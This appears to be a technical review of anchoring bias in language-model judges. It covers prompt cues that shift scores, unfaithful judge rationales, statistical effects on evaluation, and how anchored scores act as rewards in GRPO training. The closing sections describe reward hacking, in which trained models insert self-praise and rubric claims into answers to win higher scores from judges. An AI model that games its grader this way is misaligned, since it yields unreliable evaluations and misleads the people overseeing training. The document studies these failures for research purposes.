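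If the fall combined a pull toward the number with a separate penalty for having failed, removing the pull should have made the fall smaller. Instead, the warning seems to have replaced one kind of shift with another. GPT-4.1 may have stopped using the value of the score while still responding to being told that this was a second attempt. Its preference for round scores may also contribute, since the means with the warning were 4.500 and 4.043, which would fit a drop from 4.5 to 4.0 in nearly every call.

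No single explanation covers all of these results. Treating the earlier score as evidence can produce the slope seen with the plain prompt, and a stricter standard can produce a fall that is the same for every earlier score, but neither can produce both. Obedience can explain why the slope disappeared when the grader was told to disregard the score, but then the rest of the fall should have disappeared too. In the compliance test, the new errors matched the particular wrong label in the prompt, which looks more like use of evidence or copying than general strictness.

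The weighted-average model still usefully describes some judges with some prompts, but its weight isn't a fixed property of a judge. The warning result also shows a weakness of the anchoring index. Comparing only low and high earlier scores would have given an index of about 0 for the warned judge and missed a fall of 0.46 points, which is visible only in comparison with the baseline condition.

### Unrelated numbers in factual estimates

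The copying explanation predicts that even an unrelated number will shift the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test unrelated numbers, but several studies of factual estimates did. The results of those studies may not apply to grading, because a factual question has a correct answer that the model may have learned, while a grade depends on applying a rubric to a text.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible numbers. They began each prompt with a sentence that mentioned a slot machine and a low or high number. In the control prompt, they replaced that number with X's of the same token length to isolate the number's effect.

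All four models shifted their answers toward the number. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a low number lowered the average answer by 14% of the range of options, and a high one raised it by 20%. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were 6% down and 2% up. If the options span the distance between the two anchors, the anchoring indices are roughly 0.34 for Qwen and 0.09 for Llama.

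A number can therefore shift an answer without being evidence or an instruction. However, the slot machine's number was always one of the nine options, so the model may have favoured an option it had already seen in the prompt rather than moved its estimate toward the number. Leaving that number out of the options would test this.

Relevance still seems to matter in larger models. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of introducing a number. In one, the model first judged whether the answer was higher or lower than the number, then estimated the answer. In the other, the prompt only mentioned an unrelated number, such as a slot-machine result. The number clearly affected GPT-4o on 37% of the questions in the first set-up and 13% in the second. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the figures were 32% and 15%.

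The two smallest models showed the opposite pattern. Llama-3.2-1B was affected on 48% of the comparison questions and 68% of the questions with an unrelated number. Perhaps very small models are more prone to copying a number, while larger ones respond more to its meaning. But the two tests used different questions and different thresholds for counting an effect, and the unrelated-number test counted changes in any direction, not only toward the anchor.

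### Where the shift arises inside a model

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal representation of every token. Researchers can change these representations at one layer and observe the effect on the answer.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions that had already shown anchoring. They disrupted the model's input, then restored the original representation of one token at one layer to see how much of the original answer came back. Restoring the tokens related to the anchor made a difference only in the first half of the layers, and Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is "shallow".

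That conclusion may be too strong. A model normally moves information from earlier tokens to the final position, where it produces its answer. After that, restoring the original token has little effect, even if later layers still use the number. The result may therefore show when the model moves the anchor's information rather than when the anchor influences the answer.

Owusu and colleagues traced the connections between model components. The connections that mattered most for anchoring were concentrated in the earlier layers of the Llama models and in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models, so anchoring doesn't seem to happen in the same place in every model.

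Their more useful finding is that, in each model, about two-thirds of the most important 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors. Connections selected with low anchors also accounted for the effect of high anchors almost as well as connections selected with high anchors did. This suggests that low and high anchors influence a model through much the same pathways. If that is also true of judges, a separate penalty for failing would have to come from something besides the number.

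Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, studied which parts of a prompt contribute to the shift, without looking inside the model. Six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, assigned a probability to every answer from 0% to 100% for questions modelled on the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the typical estimate by about 7 points, which is an anchoring index of 0.13.

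Valencia-Clavijo then removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to the answers' probabilities. In GPT-Neo-125M, estimates often rose with a higher anchor while the anchor's measured contribution fell. This can happen because the measure averages over all 101 answers. An anchor that makes high answers more likely and low ones less likely can raise the estimate a great deal without changing that average.

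### A direction for unfair scores

The most relevant study of judges' internal workings is *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took answers to 4,500 questions, added notes to them or changed their style, and had judges score each version from 1 to 10. None of the notes contained an earlier score, but some contained claims about other reviewers or about revision.

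A note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points, and a note that 92% found it helpful also lowered them, by 0.46 points. Neither a simple pull toward the higher number nor deference to the reviewers can explain the second drop. Perhaps the model treated the praise as an attempt to influence the score and graded more strictly.

The wording of a note about revision also matters. Telling the same model that a response "has been carefully revised and professionally refined" raised its scores by 0.78 points on average, while the label "This is a revision" lowered GPT-4.1's scores in the creative-writing test. The models and tasks differ, but a judge that responds to the meaning of such notes could easily treat one as a sign of polish and another as a sign of earlier failure.

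Xu and colleagues then compared the judge's internal representation of each altered answer with that of the original. For each kind of bias, they found the direction in which the representation typically moved. Adding that direction to an unaltered answer's representation lowered the answer's score, and subtracting it from an altered answer's representation brought the score back near its original level. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

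The direction from a different kind of bias had less than half the effect of the matching direction, but about three to four times the effect of a random change. Different cues therefore seem to influence the judge partly in the same way. This could be because they all tend to make the judge stricter, or because the directions partly overlap with the judge's representation of a low score.

The directions came only from answers whose scores had shifted by at least two points, so they may not describe small shifts. Xu and colleagues also note that changing a score this way doesn't prove that the judge normally produces it by the same mechanism. Applying the method to earlier scores of 1.0, 3.9 and 4.9 would show whether all three scores move the representation in the same direction by different amounts, or whether a failing score moves it in a different direction.

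### Whether judges' reasons admit the influence

Many judges give a written reason for each score, which might show what influenced it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether these reasons mention irrelevant labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. The texts stayed the same, but the labels giving their supposed date or source changed.

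GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points. The same swap shifted Gemini's choices by 16 points. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. None of the reasons given for the choices mentioned a label.

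The prompt partly explains why the judge did not mention the date. The judge had to give "a brief explanation of why this response is better" and consider correctness and clarity, so a remark about the date would have been an odd reply. It also had to give the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have contributed to the verdict.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges. The table covers five of them. It gives the shift toward the answer with the newer date, in percentage points, and the share of reasons that mentioned the date.

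| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Reasons that mention the date | Stories: shift | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |

A judge that mentions a label is not necessarily less influenced by it. Qwen and Gemma often mentioned the date when judging factual answers, but their verdicts shifted about as much as those of Llama and GPT-4o, which never did. On the stories, Claude 3 Haiku, the sixth judge, never mentioned the date and had the largest shift, at 71 points.

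Judges may be more likely to mention a cue when it sounds like a legitimate reason for a score. Age can be such a reason for a factual answer, which may be out of date, but it has little to do with the quality of a story. Ye and colleagues similarly found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but did not disclose the influence of a note about refinement.

A model's explanation can also change when its verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare summaries. In most of the tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other by the same model. The prompt showed no labels, correct or incorrect labels for the kind of system that wrote each summary, or an uninformative badge. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations differed greatly from those written without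 labels, by a reported 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That figure is hard to take literally. By the paper's formula, 0.75 corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would make the two explanations almost opposites. Two explanations of the same verdict are rarely that different. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines. The researchers report no confidence intervals, and they don't show how much explanations change after a trivial edit to the prompt.

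They also showed the judges false labels and then revealed the true ones. With the ordinary prompt, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. When the judges had to quote evidence for each criterion before scoring, they changed only 5% to 22%. But the experiment had no control in which the judges reconsidered without new labels. The evidence-first prompt also produced many more ties, so there may have been fewer clear preferences for the labels to reverse.

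None of these studies used a score as the cue, but the earlier-score experiment could provide that evidence because its judges returned a rationale with every score. Counting the rationales that mention the earlier score or attempt would show whether judges report its influence. Comparing the faults listed in the anchored and baseline rationales would help explain why the scores differ. If the anchored rationales list more faults, the judge has probably become stricter. If the faults are the same but the score is lower, the earlier score probably changed the new one without changing how the judge assessed the answer.

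## What anchoring does to the reliability of automated evaluation

Developers usually deal with an unreliable judge by repeating the grading, adding more judges or correcting the scores against a human-labelled sample. These methods work well against random error, but anchoring is a systematic error and can persist despite all of them.

### Averaging repeated scores

Suppose an answer deserves 4.2, a judge's scores for it have a random error of 0.5 (one standard deviation), and an earlier score in the prompt lowers each of them by 0.4. Kapetanovic and colleagues measured a shift of about this size for GPT-4.1, even after averaging 400 calls for each text in each condition, 100 at each of four temperatures.

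Averaging n calls divides the random error by √n, so 25 calls reduce it from 0.5 to 0.5/5 = 0.1. The average still settles at 3.8, because every call contains the same shift. The typical total error combines both parts:

- one call: √(0.5² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.64
- 25 calls: √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41

More calls bring the total closer to 0.4 but never below it.

Averaging can make a decision worse. If the pass mark is 4.0 and the errors follow a normal distribution, this answer passes 34% of the time on a single anchored call, but 2% of the time on the average of 25. Without the anchor, the same averaging would raise its chance of passing from 66% to 98%.

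Showing a different earlier score in each call and averaging the results would cancel out the effect of differences between those earlier scores, but not the shift caused by their average. It would remove the whole shift only if the earlier scores were centred on the score the answer would get without them. In the Kapetanovic experiment, the random scores averaged about 2, well below what the answers normally received.

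*LLM Judges as Raters* shows that a judge's scores can be consistent but wrong. At the usual temperature, nine of its twelve judges met the audit's standard for self-consistency with a single call per essay, and the other three needed two. Yet the twelve judges' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human marks to 189 points below them, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The best judge's error was smaller than the typical gap between two trained human raters on only one of the four sets of English essays. The prompts contained no earlier scores, so the judges weren't anchoring on them, but as with anchoring, repeating the call doesn't remove a consistent error.

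### Agreement can rise while accuracy falls

A shared anchor also makes judges look more reliable than they are. Let Q be an answer's true quality, E₁ and E₂ the errors of two judges, and A a random anchor that both judges see. All four are independent and vary across answers with a variance of 1.

Without the anchor, the judges' scores are Q + E₁ and Q + E₂. Each has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The scores share only Q, so their covariance is 1, and so is the covariance of each score with Q. Dividing each covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlations:

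- between the judges: 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.50
- between each judge and true quality: 1 / (√2 × 1) ≈ 0.71

Now let each judge put half its weight on the anchor, so that the first score is (Q + E₁ + A)/2. Halving a score doesn't affect its correlations, so Q + E₁ + A will do. Its variance is 3, and the two scores now share both Q and A, which gives them a covariance of 2:

- between the judges: 2 / (√3 × √3) ≈ 0.67
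- between each judge and true quality: 1 / (√3 × 1) ≈ 0.58

A team that checked only whether its judges agreed would take this for an improvement.

A good anchor would raise agreement too. Suppose the anchor is the score of a third grader as accurate as the two judges, so that A = Q + E₃. The first judge's score becomes Q + E₁/2 + E₃/2, which has a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 1.25 with the second judge's score.

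| Anchor, with half the weight | Correlation between the judges | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Random number | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Score from an equally good third grader | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Agreement between judges can't show whether an anchor made their scores more or less accurate. Measuring that requires comparing the scores with something outside the panel, such as human labels.

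A weight of 0.5 is large. With a weight of 0.2, which is closer to the estimates for earlier scores, the random anchor would change the two correlations only slightly, to 0.52 and 0.70, but it could still move many scores across a pass mark.

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, found that a starting number made individual judges more consistent with themselves. The experiment covered 378 player actions in an exercise where an AI referee sets the target that a 20-sided die has to reach. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and ran the judges, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, twice. When they set the target themselves, the second run changed 14% to 16% of the outcomes. When they adjusted a target from the rulebook, it changed only 3% to 6%. The second method also limited how far they could depart from the rulebook, so anchoring explains at most part of the difference. The exercise has no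 correct answers, so the more consistent rulings may not have been better.

### Panels that share their mistakes

Adding different judges helps most when their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven model families, which had to classify how one sentence relates to another. The right answer was the majority label of 100 people. A standard formula converts n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

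n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. With the same individual error rates but independent errors, the vote should have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

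Anchoring is one possible cause of shared errors, but Kohli didn't test for it. The prompts contained no earlier scores or scored examples, so something else must have produced the correlation between errors. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature made almost no difference, while step-by-step reasoning made the errors slightly more similar.

If all the judges on a panel see the same earlier score, anchoring would add to this. The model from the previous section gives a rough size for the effect. If each judge puts half the weight on the same random anchor, their errors become E₁ + A, E₂ + A and so on, which have a correlation of 0.5. Nine otherwise independent judges would then be equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. With a weight of 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 6. At half weight, the average score of even an unlimited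 number of anchored judges would correlate at only 0.71 with true quality, the same as the score of one judge who never saw the anchor.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation was 0.21 for five small open models, each used with two prompts, on a larger set of pairs. Hossain and colleagues did not identify what caused the higher correlation among the first three judges.

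Ignoring shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs and tested whether one set of responses was significantly better. The difference was significant in 79% of the samples when they counted every judge's vote as a separate observation, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on its users. Two judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real results. A team could check for anchoring by comparing judges' agreement with each other to their agreement with human labels, with and without the earlier score in the prompt. If the score raises only the agreement between judges, the extra agreement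 probably comes from the anchor.

### When rankings survive

Many evaluations only need to rank systems. Under the weighted-average model, using the same anchor for every system narrows the gaps between their mean scores but preserves their ranking.

The order can change if the anchors differ. Suppose System A's answers deserve an average of 4.2 and System B's deserve 4.0. The judge sees an earlier score of 2 with A's answers and 4 with B's, and gives the anchor a weight of 0.2:

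- System A: 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.76
- System B: 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.00

The worse system wins, as it does whenever the difference between the anchors is more than (1 − w)/w times the difference in quality, which here is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points. The closer two systems are in quality, the smaller the difference in anchors needed to reverse their ranking.

Such differences could arise in a revision loop. If one system writes poor first drafts but revises them well, its low early scores would pull down its final grades relative to those of a system that starts well and hardly improves. Comparing the two systems' final grades would then partly measure the quality of their first drafts.

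Identical anchors can still change how systems rank if they affect some scores more than others. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that scores fell much less for code reviews than for factual answers, so a system tested mostly on code would lose fewer points than one tested mostly on facts.

Pass rates are more sensitive to anchoring than average scores are. Suppose that without an anchor, every answer from System A would get 4.1, while half of System B's would get 5 and the other half 3. With a pass mark of 4.0, A passes every time and B half the time. If an anchor lowers every score by 0.2, A never passes and B still passes half the time. A still has the higher average score, 3.9 to B's 3.8, but it now has the lower pass rate.

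In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied the replacement of a judge by a newer version, but their categories are also useful for sorting these cases. They distinguish a shift of the whole scale, a change in the order of the items, and a loss of resolution, in which the judge gives nearly everything the same score. A constant correction can fix the first. The second requires new scores, because two items with the same old score may deserve different new ones. No correction can fix the third, because the scores no longer distinguish most of the items.

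Their results show that the average shift in scores is a poor guide to changes in ranking. Switching from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 raised the scores of research proposals by about a third of a standard deviation on average and also changed 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, though some of that turnover is ordinary noise. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Anchoring could cause all three problems. An anchor shared by all proposals mostly shifts and compresses the scale, anchors that differ between proposals change their order, and a judge that copies the number in its prompt distinguishes less between proposals.

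### Correcting scores with human labels

If people label a sample of the answers, a team can estimate how often the judge errs and correct the overall result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a method for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. It needs two rates from the labelled sample: the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (q₁) and the share of incorrect answers that it rejects (q₀). If the judge accepts a share p of the new answers, the corrected estimate of the share that is correct is

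(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, and 60% of the new answers are correct. The judge will accept 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66% of them. The correction gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.60, which is the true figure.

This correction works even if the new answers are better or worse overall than the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that several other correction methods become biased then. Their method still assumes that the judge treats correct answers the same way in the labelled sample and in use, and likewise for incorrect answers. They warn that the length or style of the answers or the type of prompt could break this assumption.

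A different anchor could also make the correction inaccurate. Suppose the labelled answers had no earlier scores attached, but in use the judge is shown failing scores and becomes stricter, accepting 80% of correct answers and rejecting 80% of incorrect ones. If 60% of the new answers are correct, it will accept 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of them, and the old correction turns this into (0.56 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 ≈ 43%. The uncorrected figure is 4 points too low, and the corrected one is 17 points too low. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without removing this error.

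If the same kinds of anchors appear in the sample and in actual use, the estimated error rates already include their effect. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long answers, and a team could do the same for low and high earlier scores. People would need to label each answer only once, because the judge can grade it again with each anchor. It is simpler to leave earlier scores out of the prompts, both in the sample and in actual use.

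The essay audit tested corrections to numerical scores, based on 100 essays with human marks. Adding a constant to each judge's scores reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160 on the 1,000-point scale, and fitting a straight line reduced it to 154. A straight line suits a fixed anchor because the weighted-average model is linear. Neither correction removed a judge's disagreements with people about particular essays. Taking the human marks as correct and 600 as the pass mark, the strictest of the cheaper judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction and 10% after, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%.

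These corrections also become outdated when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a correction fitted to the older version would leave the newer one's scores far too low.

### The case for scored examples

The main argument for deliberately showing a judge scores is that scored examples can improve its agreement with people. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the toxicity of 521 sentences. With a minimal prompt, the judges' average scores differed from the human ones by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. With a long prompt that included scored examples, the difference was 0.12, and agreement on individual sentences also improved.

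The long prompt also added a description of each score, scoring principles and a reasoning procedure, so the gain may not come from the examples. Part of the gain seems to come from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges with shorter prompts tended to overestimate how toxic sentences were. Prompt detail made almost no difference for sentiment, which the judges already rated well.

Still, a scored example is less risky than an earlier score for two reasons. It usually stays the same for every item, so it should shift the scale without favouring one system. A good set of examples also conveys the intended standard. Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose sentences that people had rated consistently and that fell close to the points of the scale, so the sentences' scores were informative.

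But a correct reference doesn't always help. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well judges evaluate AI agents' use of software tools. Showing GPT-5.4 the correct sequence of steps lowered its agreement with a programmed check by 1.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes caught a flaw without the reference but excused the same flaw with it, because the agent's steps looked logical next to the reference. The references had no scores attached, so the text alone can mislead a judge.

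Designers can test their own examples on human-scored answers that don't appear in the prompt. They should check the average error and the ranking separately, because examples can correct the average error without improving the ranking, as happened with the physics essays.

### Judges newer than the experiments

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested judges from 2024 and 2025. Some other experiments in this report used newer models. For example, experiments on stated error counts used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and experiments on scoring several criteria in one reply used GPT-5.6 Luna. There seem to be no published tests of score anchoring on the strongest public models of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

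The closest recent evidence concerns anchoring on an earlier verdict rather than a score. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open models as judges of AI agents' work. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge graded every item three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then repeated this with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

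The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. A small part of this may be noise, since taking the majority of three runs reduces random changes but doesn't eliminate them. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work anyway. In about 70% of the cases where the two Claude models reversed a correct verdict, they investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

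The Claude models also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. The longer investigation may not be the cause, since harder cases probably take longer and are easier to sway. Still, the pattern suggests that access to evidence doesn't reliably protect against anchoring. In a related test on Sonnet 4.6, a note from a domain expert had the largest effect, and one from an earlier AI judge had the smallest, though it was still substantial.

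Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may not react to an earlier score as GPT-4.1 did, since models of similar age ranged from near-total copying to almost no response in the stated-count experiment. Kapetanovic and colleagues have released their prompts and code, and repeating their main test on one new judge would take 24,000 calls. Grading 200 texts ten times each with the earlier score and ten times each without it would be better and take only 4,000 calls. The small number of texts limited the original result more than the number of calls did.

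## What anchored scores do when they are used for training

When an anchored score is used as a reward in training, the error can change how the model writes later answers, whereas in an evaluation it only makes one answer's score wrong. The damage depends mainly on whether the anchor shifts the scores of all the answers being compared or only some of them.

### How a score becomes a reward

Training on AI feedback goes back at least to 2022, when *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues) used a fixed set of written principles to guide training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces today's rewards based on explicit criteria to that paper. *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues) followed in 2023. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the model being trained also scored its own answers one at a time, as *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative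 Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes.

Many current systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers and the judge scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical rubric-based reward. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points. One rubric, for a question about neck pain from phone use, includes 9 points for advice on relieving the strain and improving posture, 6 points for suggesting less texting and more calls, and a deduction of 5 for not mentioning when to seek professional help. If these were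 the only criteria, an answer with only the posture advice would get (9 − 5)/15 ≈ 0.27. If the judge wrongly decided that the answer also met the texting criterion, the reward would rise to 10/15 ≈ 0.67.

### What the group average removes

Suppose a judge gives four answers 3, 4, 4 and 5. The table shows how their advantages change if an anchor lowers all four scores, or only the highest.

| Case | Scores | Average | Advantages |
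|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | −1, 0, 0, +1 |
| All four fall by 0.4 | 2.6, 3.6, 3.6, 4.6 | 3.6 | −1, 0, 0, +1 |
| Only the best falls by 0.7 | 3, 4, 4, 4.3 | 3.825 | −0.825, +0.175, +0.175, +0.475 |

If all four answers' scores fall by the same amount, the average falls equally and each answer's advantage stays the same. If only the best answer loses 0.7 points, its advantage drops from 1 to 0.475, and training now makes the two middling answers, which were neutral before, slightly more likely.

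GRPO usually also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as in Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, and *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). With this division, the best answer's advantage in the last row falls from 1.41 to 0.97, a loss of about a third instead of about half.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels a shared pull toward an anchor, as in the weighted-average model. If all four answers share an anchor of 2 with a weight of 0.2, the scores become 2.8, 3.6, 3.6 and 4.4. The gaps between scores and the standard deviation both shrink by a fifth, so the advantages stay the same.

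A whole group of answers can share an anchor, such as a scored reference answer, a scored example or an error count stated in the task. The judge prompt that Wang, Shi and colleagues use contains a mild one, a sample reply in which two criteria are met and two are not. Under the reward rule, shared anchors should mostly cancel out. This fits a test without training, in which Lail and Markham showed a scored example with all four candidate answers. The example hardly changed GPT-5.4's accuracy once they averaged eight scores per answer. But no study seems to have checked whether an earlier score shifts the scores of strong and weak answers to the same question equally. Kapetanovic and colleagues couldn't check this because they graded only one answer per task.

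Whole-number scores are an exception. Suppose the judge's underlying assessments of the four answers are 3.2, 3.8, 4.2 and 4.8, which it rounds to 3, 4, 4 and 5. An anchor of 2 with a weight of 0.2 changes them to 2.96, 3.44, 3.76 and 4.24, which round to 3, 3, 4 and 4, so the best answer now ties with the second best. With an anchor of 4 and a weight of 0.4, all four would round to 4, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

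Ties are common even without a deliberate anchor. In Lail and Markham's baseline condition, with scores from 1 to 10, 20.4% of queries ended in a tie when each answer got one score, but only 4.5% did when eight scores were averaged. Averaging helps when a judge gives the same answer a 4 on some calls and a 5 on others. If the anchor makes the judge give the same number on every call, averaging can't recover the difference between two answers.

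Thresholds are another exception. Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. If a shared anchor led the judge to give no credit instead of half credit to every answer on one such criterion, every answer in the group would get a reward of zero.

### Anchors that differ between answers

If the judge sees a different random score with each answer, subtracting the group average can't remove the effect. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and have a weight of 0.2 in the judge's grade. Their standard deviation is about 1.15, so they add about 0.23 points of noise to each grade. If the judge's own noise is 0.5, the total is √(0.5² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.55. Training would need roughly a fifth more scored answers to reach the same precision, which is manageable.

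The noise matters more when the answers are about equally good. If all four deserve a 4 and a low anchor reduces one score to 3.6, the advantages after division are +0.58 for three answers and −1.73 for the fourth. A reduction to 3.96 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. Over many questions, these random errors have no consistent direction, so they should slow learning rather than train the model into consistent bad behavior. This is an inference from the reward rule, and it would not hold if the anchors were related to the content of the answers.

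Ordinary training may already include an anchor of that related kind. The judge in *OPD Before RL* returns its verdicts on all the criteria as one list, with no explanation, so earlier verdicts may anchor later ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also describes a judge that evaluates all criteria in one call. If meeting the 9-point criterion in the neck-pain rubric made the judge 10 percentage points more likely to credit the 6-point one, the first criterion would be worth (9 + 0.1 × 6)/15 = 0.64 of the reward instead of 0.60, and training would slightly overemphasize it. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion, which removes this anchor.

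Using several judges can reduce random errors but may do little about an anchor they all share. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed the results. Averaging the judges' scores didn't beat the best single judge. The paper's better method gives more weight to confident judges and leaves out answers on which the judges strongly disagree.

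Neither step would necessarily catch anchoring. Judges that see the same earlier score may agree more because of it, and the method would then keep those answers. An anchor can also make a judge look more confident. In the creative-writing test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 became almost certain of the first digit of its score when it was shown the earlier score. A method that rewards confidence would have given GPT-4.1 more weight as a result.

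### Numbers the model can write itself

The most dangerous anchors are those that the model being trained can write into its own answers. Suppose four answers each deserve a 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, and one of them ends with "I would give this answer 5 out of 5". If the judge gives that claim a weight of 0.2, the answer scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4. After subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the answer's advantage is 1.73, the highest possible in a group of four, although it is no better than the others.

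The model would then add such lines more often. Once every answer had one, they would no longer give any answer an advantage, but the reward would not train the model to stop adding them.

This example depends on an assumed weight, and no training experiment seems to have tested self-assigned grades, though there is evidence about claims made in words. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues trained small Qwen models on science questions in two ways. In one version, the model first learned to imitate complete answers by a larger model given the rubric. In the other, it wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's word-by-word probabilities. Both versions then trained on the judge's scores.

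After 600 steps of that training, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers in the first version for mentioning the rubric or praising their own correctness or structure, compared with 1.7% in the second. One flagged answer, to a question asking for a physics derivation, stated that it covered the full derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric. It got full marks, while an answer from the second version that gave actual formulas got 0.648.

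The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it not to credit such claims. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 in the first version and from 0.894 to 0.889 in the second. The second version is a weak control, because regrading 1.7% of the answers could lower the average by at most 0.017. A stricter instruction might also have lowered the scores of answers with no such claims. Still, the drop in the first version is large, and the physics example shows that the judge sometimes accepted a claim in place of the work.

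In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a weakness of this kind to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge detected self-praise. The model began to exploit the bonus after about 480 steps on an instruction-following dataset and about 460 on a health dataset. The table shows the model's results on a related benchmark for each dataset.

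| Training | Instruction following | Health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary reward | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Ordinary reward plus self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |

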